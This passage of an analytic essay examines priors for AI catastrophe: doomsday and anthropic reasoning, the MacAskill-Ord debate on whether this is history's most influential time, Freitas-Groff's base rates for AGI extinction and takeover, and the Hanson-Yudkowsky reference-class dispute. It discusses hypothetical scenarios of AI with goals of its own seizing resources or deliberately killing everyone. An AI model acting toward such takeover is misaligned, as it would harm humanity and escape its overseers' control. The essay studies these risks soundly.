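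They keep the second fact because they think Neal's method leads to presumptuous conclusions about alien life. With one wide prior, Alice would be 99.9% sure, just from the fact that she exists, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

Neal also objected that the last survivor of a catastrophe would have to conclude that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but point out that the survivor would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, and that this knowledge could easily outweigh the factor of 1/N.

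Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. For example, Alice can estimate how many members of the genus *Homo* will ever live by treating herself as selected either from the whole genus or from *Homo sapiens* alone, and the two calculations differ only by a factor that does not affect this estimate. But for a question about future digital minds, a large enough class would presumably include them, and people disagree about whether such minds would be observers. Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

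### Digital minds and successors

A person's birth rank is not evidence about what will end the series of births. If AI accounted for a tenth of the probability of early extinction before the doomsday shift, it still accounts for a tenth afterwards. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin argues that the doomsday argument predicts only the end of a reference class, which could happen if humans all died, became cyborgs or merged into a single superintelligence.

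The table shows how much this matters by applying the self-sampling assumption to three futures with equal priors, first counting only humans and then also counting digital minds.

| Future | Humans who ever live | Humans and digital minds | Posterior, counting humans | Posterior, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 200 billion | 200 billion | 50% | 99.8% |
| Digital minds succeed humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 50% | 0.1% |
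| A long human future | 200 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If only humans count, the argument rules out little except a long future with many human births. It doesn't make a massacre any more or less likely than a peaceful handover to AI. If digital minds also count, the argument makes a populous AI civilization very unlikely too, including one whose founders killed us. The AI catastrophes that remain likely are those that leave few minds of any kind. If we add the self-indication assumption, each of the three futures keeps its probability of one third.

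Leslie thought the choice would make little difference over the next few centuries, because he saw little chance of machines that people would want to call human. Bostrom replied that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, gives larger minds more weight when reasoning about which observer we should expect to be. Otherwise it would be surprising to find ourselves human, since other animals greatly outnumber us. But under this weighting, humans would be atypical if superintelligent AI came to dominate the future, so Pereira concludes that such AI is less likely ever to exist. This form of doomsday reasoning therefore lowers the estimated risk from AI.

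A different version of the argument could raise that risk. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) applies the argument to civilizations throughout the universe and concludes that we should worry more about dangers that all civilizations face than about local ones. For example, the possibility that supernovas are deadlier than we think should worry us more than the possibility that one particular star will explode. Turchin lists AI among the dangers that might be universal.

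Self-indication can also support pessimism. Turchin describes an argument by Katja Grace about why we see no civilizations spreading through space. Perhaps civilizations like ours almost never arise, or many arise and nearly all fail before they spread. The second explanation implies many more observers at our stage, so self-indication favors it. But AI does not fit well as the cause of these failures, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space itself, and we don't see that either.

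### Extinction and our own importance

In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects the original argument but defends a similar one based on our importance instead of our birth rank. A person's importance here depends on how much the most consequential action open to them could be expected to change the value of human history. Some writers believe we live in a "time of perils", when humans can already destroy themselves but have not yet spread to other planets. If so, people who can slightly change the odds of survival are among the most important who will ever live.

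Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live through this period and that nobody else is as important. Those people make up 10% of everyone if humanity ends after 100 billion people, but only 0.01% if it reaches 100 trillion. We are therefore 1,000 times more likely to find ourselves among them if humanity ends early, which raises a 5% prior probability of early extinction to 98%.

Mogensen argues that self-indication does not cancel this shift, because it has already cancelled an earlier one. The first thing each of us knows is "I am here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies in both the short history and the long one. Knowing this favors the short history by a factor of 1,000, which self-indication cancels. It also tells us that we were born before anyone who exists only in the long history, so learning our birth rank adds nothing, and the original argument fails.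 But it does not tell us that we are more important than those later people, so Mogensen treats our importance as new evidence.

This step looks doubtful on Mogensen's own numbers. Whether history is short or long, all 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion. Someone who already knows that they are among the first 100 billion has a 10% chance of being important in either case, so the Bayes factor is 1. It would be 1,000 only if they had no idea when in a long history the important people would live. But anyone who believes in a time of perils has a reason to expect it to come early, since humanity has to get through it before it can spread out and become safe.

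Mogensen also argues that someone can accept the reasoning without expecting extinction if they doubt that we have much influence over the long-run future. For example, suppose they start with a 10% probability that our influence is so small that a tenth of all people would share our position, however long history lasts. If they otherwise keep Mogensen's numbers, the probability of early extinction falls from 98% to 34%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a long future that we can do little to bring about. Mogensen leans toward this response, but is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would then still be a high priority. The philosopher William MacAskill also uses self-sampling to question how influential our time is.

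### Use in estimates of AI risk

The doomsday argument seems to play almost no part in published estimates of AI risk, although nobody appears to have counted how many use it. Turchin found around 100 articles about the argument, 20 of them from 2013 to 2018, but did not examine how often forecasters use it.

The published estimates also suggest that few forecasters apply the doomsday argument. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would raise Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe to 99.5%, and even the 1 in 600 that Pierson and Gibert put to Thorstad to 63%. A forecaster who gives a probability of a few percent has presumably rejected the argument or never considered it.

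Someone who thinks the doomsday argument is probably wrong may still have to take it into account. Turchin estimated from researchers' opinions that some form of it has about a 40% chance of being valid. Suppose a person's ordinary estimate of early extinction is 1%, which the doomsday shift would raise to 91%. If they weight the two estimates by Turchin's figure, they get 37%. If they give the argument only a 10% chance of being valid, they get 10%. To keep their estimate below 2%, they must be about 99% sure that the argument fails.

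## Whether we live at the most influential time in history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption to question a view about AI that he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than to predict when humanity will end. They expect that in the coming decades or centuries an AI system will become able to improve its own intelligence. Within days or weeks, it could gain the power to decide how all the resources humans could ever reach will be used. People's preferences will shape the rest of history if they manage to align the AI with human values, and the AI's goals will shape it if they don't.

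If the Bostrom-Yudkowsky view is right, people who can affect the outcome are among the most influential who will ever live. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so MacAskill argues that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we are so influential must also reject the view.

He raised the question to help people who care about the long-run future decide whether to spend their money now or invest it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good. He therefore defines a person's influence as how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount directly. He tests the claim that humanity has a vast future ahead of it and that hardly anyone, past or future, has more influence than we do.

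### A prior of 1 in 100 million

Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior probability of being among the m most influential of n people is m/n. If there are 100 trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. MacAskill thinks the number of people could be far higher. If humans settled 0.1% of the stars in our galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance would be 1 in a million trillion.

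Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. He says a randomized trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3. The arguments that AI will soon decide the future are informal, and he thought few outside critics had examined them in depth. He saw no reason to give them three million times as much weight as a well-run trial.

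Bayes factors multiply, so seven independent arguments with a factor of 10 each would be enough. But the arguments about superintelligence share many premises, so it would be hard to find seven that are independent.

Enormous Bayes factors are also common. The chance of dealing any particular sequence from a shuffled deck of 52 cards is about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe the sequence they see on the table. MacAskill uses this example, but argues that the claim that we live at the most influential time is "fishy" as well as improbable.

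### Why the claim seems fishy

If someone deals a whole deck in perfect order, we should suspect that it wasn't shuffled, even if we were almost sure beforehand that it was. A random-looking sequence gives no such reason for doubt, because it would be no more likely if the deck were unshuffled.

MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the most influential time is like seeing the deck in perfect order, because poor reasoning could easily produce that impression. People notice events in their own time more than those in other times, and people who want more action on extinction risk may exaggerate the risk. He quotes Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

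An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), estimates how much apparent evidence that we live at such a time should raise the probability that we do. MacAskill supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly see such evidence, and that people at about 1% of other times would too, perhaps during the Reformation or the world wars. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100 million only to about 1 in a million.

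The 1% is a guess, and it is the same for all apparent evidence. People often feel they are living through great events, but measurements of AI systems taking over AI research would be much rarer at other times, so they would have a larger Bayes factor.

People can also be wrong to distrust the impression that their own time is special. One commenter on the 2019 post noted that Isaac Newton seems to have explained away the rapid progress of his day by supposing that humans had not existed for long. MacAskill replied that people's failure to notice some important times is no reason to assign a high probability to living in one.

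deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, makes a simpler version of the argument against people who expect AI to overhaul civilization. In the passage quoted by Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, deBoer supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years, 50,000 of them still to come, and that a person lives for 100. If a decisive event is equally likely to happen in any year, the chance that it happens in a given person's lifetime is 1 in 3,000. But if it is equally likely to happen at any birth, and births continue at 140 million a year, the chance is about 1 in 500. Counting births matters even more in Ord's reply to MacAskill.

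### Ord's alternative prior

Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on its prior. He agreed that the available evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low prior, but thought MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. If the future has no fixed end, he argued, the probability that a given time is the most influential should decline the further away that time is, instead of staying level up to an arbitrary cut-off. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would also prevent any later event of the same kind, which makes early dates more likely.

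He counted 2,000 centuries of human history without such an event. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 2,002 chance that one happens this century, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 4,002. But Ord preferred to count people. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This raises the chance to about 5% under Laplace's rule and 2.5% under the Jeffreys prior. Another commenter added up the years everyone has lived and got about 1 in 7 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 14 under the Jeffreys prior.

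| Claim | Method | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people | Self-sampling, 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| This is the most influential century | MacAskill's 2019 estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| A decisive event happens this century | Jeffreys prior, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 445 |
| A decisive event happens this century | Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 |
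| A decisive event happens this century | Jeffreys prior, counting people | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| A decisive event happens this century | Laplace's rule, counting people | 5% | 2.1 |

Ord's prior has its own problem, because it makes the event likely to have happened long ago. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event doesn't happen in the first 2,000 centuries. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it ruled the prior out. The Jeffreys prior does better, giving the same outcome a chance of about 1 in 79.

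This also weakens Ord's claim that someone unsure which prior to use would still end up with a substantial probability. Suppose they give equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a prior with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100,000. If they update each prior on the 2,000 centuries and average the results, they get about 1 in 4,000. But if they also update the weights, Laplace's rule loses nearly all its weight, because it made the outcome of those centuries so unlikely, and the result is about 1 in 100,000. When a commenter suggested a similar approach, Ord agreed that it might lessen or eliminate the effect he had described.

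### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers about other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions of people would follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when the total population is very uncertain or when an early event rules out later ones, not for an arbitrary superlative when the population is known.

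MacAskill also pointed out that the probabilities don't add up to one. Suppose that exactly three people will ever live. Applying Laplace's rule to each in turn, the chance that one of them is the most influential is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

But one of them has to be the most influential. The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens, which is possible for a lock-in of values but not for a most influential time. Laplace's rule therefore doesn't suit MacAskill's claim, but it may still suit Ord's.

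The start date is a more serious difficulty. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 20,002 if we count the 20,000 centuries since the genus *Homo* appeared, but 1 in 5 if we count the about three centuries since the industrial revolution began. Ord answered that the exact beginning of humanity matters little when counting people, because early populations were so small. This is a good answer about when humans began, but it leaves open whether to start with the first humans or with the first technology that could lock in values. A commenter added that MacAskill's uniform prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as a start date.

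MacAskill also worried, less confidently, that Laplace's rule would give the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values and of any other set of values. With enough possibilities, some kind of lock-in this century would become almost certain. Ord suggested judging how long each event would take to have a 50% chance of happening, then using Laplace's rule only to update on the time that has passed. Davidson later did much the same for AGI. This avoids the problem, but it bases the starting probability on a judgment about the event rather than on ignorance.

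### When the size of the future is uncertain

Ord also objected to how MacAskill had calculated his original prior. In 2019 MacAskill had supposed a 0.01% chance that civilization would last a trillion years, which makes the expected number of future centuries at least a million. He took one over this number as the prior that the present century is the most influential, then raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of the expected future. But Ord pointed out that civilization could have a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and still have a 50% chance of ending within the next century. If it did end then, it would hardly be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential.

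The mistake was to average the possible lengths of the future before dividing. William Kiely, another commenter, illustrated this with a civilization that has a 10% chance of lasting one century and a 90% chance of lasting 1,000. The expected length is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives the first century a 0.11% chance of being the most influential. But if the civilization lasts only one century, that century is certain to be the most influential. The correct figure is

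(10% × 1) + (90% × 1/1,000) = 10.09%

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, derives the general rule. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If N is known to be n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. If N is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/n over the possible values of n, weighted by their probabilities. This is E(1/N) rather than 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected population.

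The difference is large when there is a substantial chance that humanity will go extinct soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last and a 90% chance that N is 100 trillion people.

| Future | Probability | Chance of being in the top million | Contribution to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 billion people | 10% | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 100 trillion people | 90% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 111 million |

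The prior is therefore about 1 in 77,000, compared with 1 in 90 million for 1/E(N). If the longer future contains a trillion trillion people instead, the prior stays at 1 in 77,000 while 1/E(N) falls to about 1 in a million trillion, which is thirteen orders of magnitude smaller than the prior.

Almost all of this higher prior comes from the possibility of near extinction. If we knew that 100 trillion people were coming, the prior would still be 1 in 100 million. MacAskill relied on this in his reply to Kiely. He accepted that his averaging had been wrong, but said that what matters is being influential in a large future, where far more is at stake. In March 2020 he edited the post to clarify that the prior is 1/n if civilization lasts n centuries.

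Mogensen objects that MacAskill's definition changes the original claim. When the philosopher Derek Parfit called our time the "hinge of history", he meant that our survival is uncertain and depends on acting wisely. MacAskill's version includes a vast future by definition, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be vast, which is compatible with a high risk of extinction. The prior is then E(1/N), and MacAskill's argument that it is extremely low fails.

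A small future raises the prior, but that does not show that we can influence a large one. Kiely replied to MacAskill that the two are connected. If extinction is near but preventable, people in a small future could have made it large, so their choices matter even if they fail to prevent extinction.

### What the exchange settled

MacAskill and Ord were partly assigning priors to different propositions, as MacAskill noticed during the exchange. Ord was estimating the chance that extinction or lock-in happens this century, while MacAskill was estimating the chance that a given person is among the most influential in a vast future. One commenter illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which anyone is named Steve with the year that has the most Steves. One can reasonably expect a first occurrence early in history and a maximum at any time.

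Ord's 5% is five million times MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, partly because the two estimates are for different propositions. Suppose half of all decisive events leave a vast future, which lowers the 5% to 2.5%. Even if the million most influential people ever are all alive today, a random person among 8 billion has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 1 in 320,000. The difference between the propositions therefore accounts for a factor of 16,000, which leaves a factor of about 300.

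The remaining disagreement is about how much more likely early people are to be influential. MacAskill agreed that they should get more weight, but preferred to treat living early as evidence rather than build it into the prior. He thought the choice made little difference. If 100 trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 1,000. We already know our birth rank, so anyone who assumes a future that large has accepted this coincidence. If the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion, an early person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times MacAskill's prior.

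Another commenter thought this still left a puzzle, because living so early is surprising too. We may just be lucky, the future may be short, we may live in a simulation, or early people may have no unusual influence.

MacAskill's own estimate was also much higher than his prior. In 2019 he gave a 0.1% to 1% chance that this is the most influential century, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". One of his reasons for going above the prior was that our time has unusually fast economic growth, which can't last. If the world economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. He argued that someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years, which is 0.1% per century if spread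 evenly.

Someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to compare the present only with times they can pass money on to. If that means the next thousand years, a uniform prior gives the present century a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential. MacAskill still favored investing, partly because people's influence seems to have grown with their knowledge. Someone in 1600 could have done little about the long-run future, and we may look just as ignorant to our successors. Mogensen replies that this trend doesn't favor waiting if the good that people can do by investing has grown just as fast.

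MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million applies to a vast future, so it doesn't make an AI catastrophe unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to AI killing everyone this century is giving that chance to a short future. The prior counts more directly against the hope that people alive today can prevent such a catastrophe and so secure a future for trillions of others.

By 2025 MacAskill had become much more convinced that the present is special. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that people who reasoned in detail about particular trends had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI progress better than people who assumed that broad historical trends would continue. This weakens the charge of fishiness, which rested on distrust of such detailed reasoning. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger, and that the next five to ten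 years would be unusual because investment in AI could grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. Someone who started from his 2019 estimate of 0.1% to 1% would need a Bayes factor of between 99 and 999 to reach even odds. The factor of 10 million he had asked for is at least 10,000 times larger.

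## Base rates from species, technologies and products

MacAskill and Ord drew their priors mainly from humanity's place in its own history. A forecaster could instead look at how often things resembling advanced AI have caused disasters. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects dozens of such base rates to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the base rates. He called the study a rough, non-academic exercise and expected readers to adjust the result for other evidence.

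The table shows his figures for the first 50 years after superhuman AGI exists. They are forecasts for 2070 only if superhuman AGI arrives almost immediately.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that a threat kills everyone | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
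| Past inventions | Chance that a threatening invention kills everyone | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that an AI system kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Freitas-Groff weighted the averages by how plausible he found each estimate. When he combined the classes, he gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The overall arithmetic mean was 3.75%, and the geometric mean was 0.03%.

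### What happened when humans arrived

People often compare humans facing superhuman AI to gorillas facing humans. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on what we do. Freitas-Groff looked at other species partly because of this comparison and partly because many arguments about AI risk assume that intelligent agents tend to seize resources whatever their goals. If that is true, intelligent animals should do so too.

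About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BC, shortly after humans reached them. That period includes the end of the last ice age, so humans may not have caused all of these extinctions. If superhuman AGI affects us as humans affected large animals, the prior for human extinction is 50%.

But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the other seven had never driven another species to extinction. If AGI resembles a great ape species picked at random, the prior is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If it resembles a random primate, of which there are about 450 species, the prior is 0.11%. The table repeats the calculation for genera, the next larger grouping, and for the mammals under threat today.

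| AGI resembles | Megafauna species lost | Megafauna genera lost | Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 67% | 16% |
| A random great ape | 6.25% (8 species) | 16.8% (4 genera) | 2.0% (8 species) |
| A random primate | 0.11% (450 species) | 0.93% (72 genera) | 0.04% (450 species) |

Dividing by eight applies the principle of indifference to great ape species and, as in the cube factory, the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Grouping the same animals into four genera instead of eight species raises the prior from 6.25% to 16.8%.

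The choice between Laplace's rule and a raw frequency matters much less here. For great apes, with one destructive species and seven harmless ones, Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 10 chance that the next species is destructive, which makes the prior 10% instead of 6.25%. For primates, it raises the prior from 0.11% to 0.22%. By contrast, moving from great apes to primates divides the prior by 56.

It is hard to see why AGI should resemble a random ape, because superhuman AGI is by definition more capable than humans, and the one ape that caused mass extinction is also the most intelligent. Freitas-Groff acknowledged this and said that, if anything, he leaned toward thinking the species figures were too low. The figures could also be too high, because people may get to design AGI, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans turned out.

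The 50-year figures also depend on how quickly AGI would cause extinctions. Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so if AGI acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost none in its first 50 years. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to this possibility and some to the assumption that AGI does damage in proportion to how much computation it performs. Using Cotra's forecasts of computing power, he estimated about a 25% chance that within its first ten years AI would do as much thinking as humans did before the megafauna died out, and he treated this as certain within 50 years.

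Humans seem to have caused more extinctions where they arrived suddenly. They wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where their arrival was less abrupt. Freitas-Groff saw this as a historical parallel to the worry that AI might improve too quickly for people to adapt. Invasive mammals did far less damage. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores did not raise it.

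### Two ways to average

The averages for the species class, 6.69% and 0.524%, differ by a factor of 13, although they summarize the same estimates. (Elsewhere in the study, Freitas-Groff gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same two averages.)

The three figures for megafauna species alone, weighted equally, illustrate why the arithmetic and geometric means differ. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%. Freitas-Groff calculated geometric means from odds, which here are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and 1 to 899. Multiplying them gives 1 to 13,485, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 24, or 4.0%.

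The arithmetic mean comes almost entirely from the largest figure. If we divide the smallest figure by ten, the arithmetic mean stays at 18.8%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.9%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate in its class.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice if the weights express how likely each comparison is to be the right one. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance that AGI will treat us as humans treated megafauna has to accept a risk of at least 16.7% from that possibility alone. Forecasters more often use the geometric mean to pool several experts' estimates of the same event. Reference classes are more like competing hypotheses about AGI than experts, which favors 6.69% over 0.524% for someone who accepts the rest of the calculation.

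### Inventions that might have killed everyone

Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that people at the time could plausibly have feared would cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. None did, so the raw frequency is zero. He used the Jeffreys prior, which puts the chance of extinction from the next such invention at 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless ones.

The 0.6% in the first table comes from counting each invention separately. By this formula, it implies about 81 inventions. Grouping related inventions leaves about nine categories and raises the estimate to 5%. For the 6.3%, he looked at what share of today's emerging technologies seem to threaten extinction, then estimated how many past technologies would have seemed as threatening. This implies about seven such technologies.

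The table recalculates these results with other priors.

| Prior | About 7 inventions | 9 categories | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Half on "never", the rest uniform | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.015% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The estimates run from 11% down to 0.015%, all from a record in which nobody disputes that the number of extinctions is zero.

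Freitas-Groff also asked how high the risk per invention could be without making our survival very surprising. If each invention has a chance p of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 1% when p exceeds 5.5% for 81 inventions, 40% for nine categories or 49% for about seven inventions. Calculating these limits doesn't require a prior, but they rule out only very high risks.

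He recognized that the results depended heavily on the prior. He expected the Jeffreys estimates to be too high, because they start from even odds and leave out other evidence, such as humanity's long survival.

Hindsight can also distort the count. We know which inventions turned out to be harmless, and it takes some effort to imagine why anyone was afraid of them. Someone who forgets these old fears will leave those inventions out and so arrive at a higher risk for AI.

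### Other threats, AI incidents and recalls

The class of known extinction threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Its highest figure, 0.056% over 50 years, is for bioterrorism. This figure assumes one attack a year, each with a chance of about 1 in 89,000 of killing 8 billion people, a chance extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks. The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered probable for natural extinction happens to give almost the same figure over 50 years.

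Freitas-Groff thought this class probably gave too low a prior for AGI. Killing everyone by accident is very difficult, but an AI system with goals of its own might try to do it deliberately. He also considered the opposite view, that the estimate of AI risk should be lower because there is less evidence for it than for the risk from asteroids.

For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff fitted 12 curves to the deaths recorded in a database of AI incidents and extrapolated each curve to 8 billion deaths. Nine curves gave an annual chance of zero for an event that large. The other three gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600, and all were Pareto distributions, which allow for rare and enormous events. None of the 12 passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considered the exercise uninformative. The first table mistakenly gives the highest 50-year estimate as 0.104%, which is the ten-year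 value. The correct figure is about 0.5%, and the error makes the geometric mean appear to exceed the highest estimate.

Regardless of those curves, anyone who estimates the risk per AI system must also estimate how many systems there will be. In the incident data, about 1 in 9 major AI companies had reported a critical incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted society. If nine companies each have an independent 1 in 9 chance, the chance of at least one incident is 65%. Freitas-Groff found that treating each company, patent or publication as a separate system raised his extinction estimates by one or two orders of magnitude.

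Estimates for product defects range from 58.5% to 1 in 5 billion. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within 50 years of production, and 8.2% for defects that could kill someone. Producers recalled about 0.02% of US meat by weight in 2021, and Freitas-Groff assumed that recalled meat carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, a traditional US benchmark for acceptable cancer risk. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 5 billion chance of death from recalled meat. Almost any prior for AI catastrophe lies between 58.5% and 1 in 5 billion, so this reference class is little help to anyone who has not already decided how bad a defect must be to count.

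### Extinction and takeover

Freitas-Groff's second set of estimates was for takeover, by which he meant the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AGI would come to control.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of land, animal mass and other resources that one species takes | 6.0% | 0.014% |
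| Governments and corporations | Share of spending, jobs and assets they control | 20% | 29% |
| Past inventions | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| AI systems | Share of work or economic output that AI automates | 30.5% | 55.8% |

His overall takeover prior was between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, compared with averages of 0.03% to 4% for extinction. He had not expected so large a gap. (The individual figures need some caution here too. The 30.5% cannot be a correct average, because the lowest estimate in that class is 34.3%.)

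The gap exists partly because inventions have transformed the world before, whereas none has caused human extinction. The choice of prior also matters less when the record includes some successes. If two of 13 major inventions transformed the world, the next one has an 18% chance of doing so under the Jeffreys prior and a 20% chance under Laplace's rule.

But most of the takeover figures are shares of resources rather than probabilities of a disaster. If AI systems ran 30% of the economy on their owners' instructions, the takeover figure would be 30% even if nobody was in danger. Freitas-Groff noted that takeover in his sense could increase human potential, but he still expected existential risk to fall between the extinction and takeover figures. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the extinction figures are a lower limit. But the takeover figures are not an upper limit,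 because AI could control a modest share of resources and still be certain to keep humans from ever regaining power.

### Reference class tennis

Long before this study, people who wrote about AI were arguing over whether base rates could settle anything. Psychologists had found that people often predict better when they take the outside view, which means ignoring the details of a plan and asking how similar plans turned out. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly said one day before the deadline.

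The economist Robin Hanson took the same approach to AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), using past jumps in the rate of growth as his reference class. His figures came from his earlier paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over two million years. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once the shift to industry is complete. He added an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

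Growth in each era was about 150 to 240 times as fast as in the one before. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". His other model fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It split the industrial era in two, which added some smaller jumps in growth rate, and it gave doubling times for the next era from less than three weeks to four years.

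In the 2008 essay, Hanson used the same record to argue that an AI in somebody's basement would not suddenly take over the world. With each transition, the first to adopt the new way of growing had gained less of an advantage. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he conceded that identifying transitions before farming was "very speculative". Without those earlier transitions, the reference class has only two members.

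Yudkowsky objected in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people were using the outside view to end arguments. One commenter had dismissed an intelligence explosion because it belonged with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson placed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would place it with the origin of life and the emergence of human design, a class that suggests enormous change. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He thought that whatever happens with AI, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one of these classes and not the others.

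Yudkowsky accepted the outside view, which predicts from the outcomes of similar past cases, for estimating when students will finish their homework. He did so because a student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, and presumably the same forces delay it. Self-improving AI differs far more from farming than one essay differs from another, so the evidence from students does not show that forecasters should ignore arguments about how AI works. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, even though it would yield only weak, vague predictions. That may be wise, but a vague prediction still does not give forecasters a prior to update.

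Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thought what mattered was how well grounded a person's abstractions were. Yudkowsky relied on the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know how well people had made predictions with them before. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to halt conversations, but maintained that Hanson had done so in the 2008 essay.

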